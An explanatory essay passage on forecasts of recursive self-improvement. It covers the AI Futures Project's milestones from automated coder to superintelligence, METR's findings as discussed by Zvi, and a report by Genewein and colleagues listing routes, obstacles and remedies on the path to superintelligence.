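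Zvi is more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, which gives this some support, but its researchers were not confident and had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times. In McCandlish's summary of the report, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, which is a reason for caution about the extrapolation.

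### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the route into milestones. Those it used at the end of 2025 were roughly these:

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | replace its researchers too |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the typical one |
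| Top-expert-dominating AI | match the best human experts at virtually every mental task |
| Artificial superintelligence | exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed typical professionals, at virtually every mental task |

The first three milestones require skill in one field, and the last two require breadth. The sequence is a forecast version of Good's weakened argument, with step 4 falling between the third and fourth milestones. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Zvi puts METR's result several months ahead of that scenario. The comparison is loose because the scenario's early speed-ups apply only to software improvements, while METR measured the progress of whole models.

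Coding comes first partly because a computer can test a program. Choosing which experiments to run, which forecasters often call "research taste", comes later. This order fits the systems that Scientific American described, which could write code on their own but relied on people to design experiments. The milestones also depend on a separate claim, more assumed than argued for, that a system with excellent taste in AI research would quickly produce one that excelled at law or diplomacy.

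*From AGI to ASI*, a report by Genewein and colleagues, describes four routes to superintelligence from a system that already has human-level general intelligence: larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of AI design, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. Progress on one route can help the others. For example, a better design found by AI researchers would make larger models cheaper to train.

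Genewein and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which AI can improve itself. It can write better code and design better chips, as AlphaEvolve did. It can produce data that trains the next model, as AlphaZero did with its own games while its design stayed fixed. Or agents can divide up the work and use the time they save to specialise further. They list seven obstacles, with a possible remedy for each:

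| Obstacle | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money, chips or energy run short | revenue from AI, more efficient systems |
| Neural networks prove inadequate | new designs, perhaps found with the help of AI |
| Research gets harder | more capable AI researchers |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | learning from direct experience |
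| Nobody can measure general ability beyond the human level | AI that helps to write and mark the tests |
| Governments or companies slow the work down | commercial and international rivalry |

Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which of these would stop progress and which would only slow it. They illustrate the fourth with computer chips. Maintaining the historical rate of improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. AI systems might supply the extra research effort, since a company can add computing power much faster than it can train people. But they would still have to wait for factories to make the chips.

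The sixth obstacle applies most directly to a machine whose only skill is AI research. AlphaTensor could count multiplications and AlphaEvolve could time a program, so each could immediately measure whether a change had helped. A machine trying to build an AI that was better at diplomacy would have no such score, and it might take years to find out whether the treaties held.
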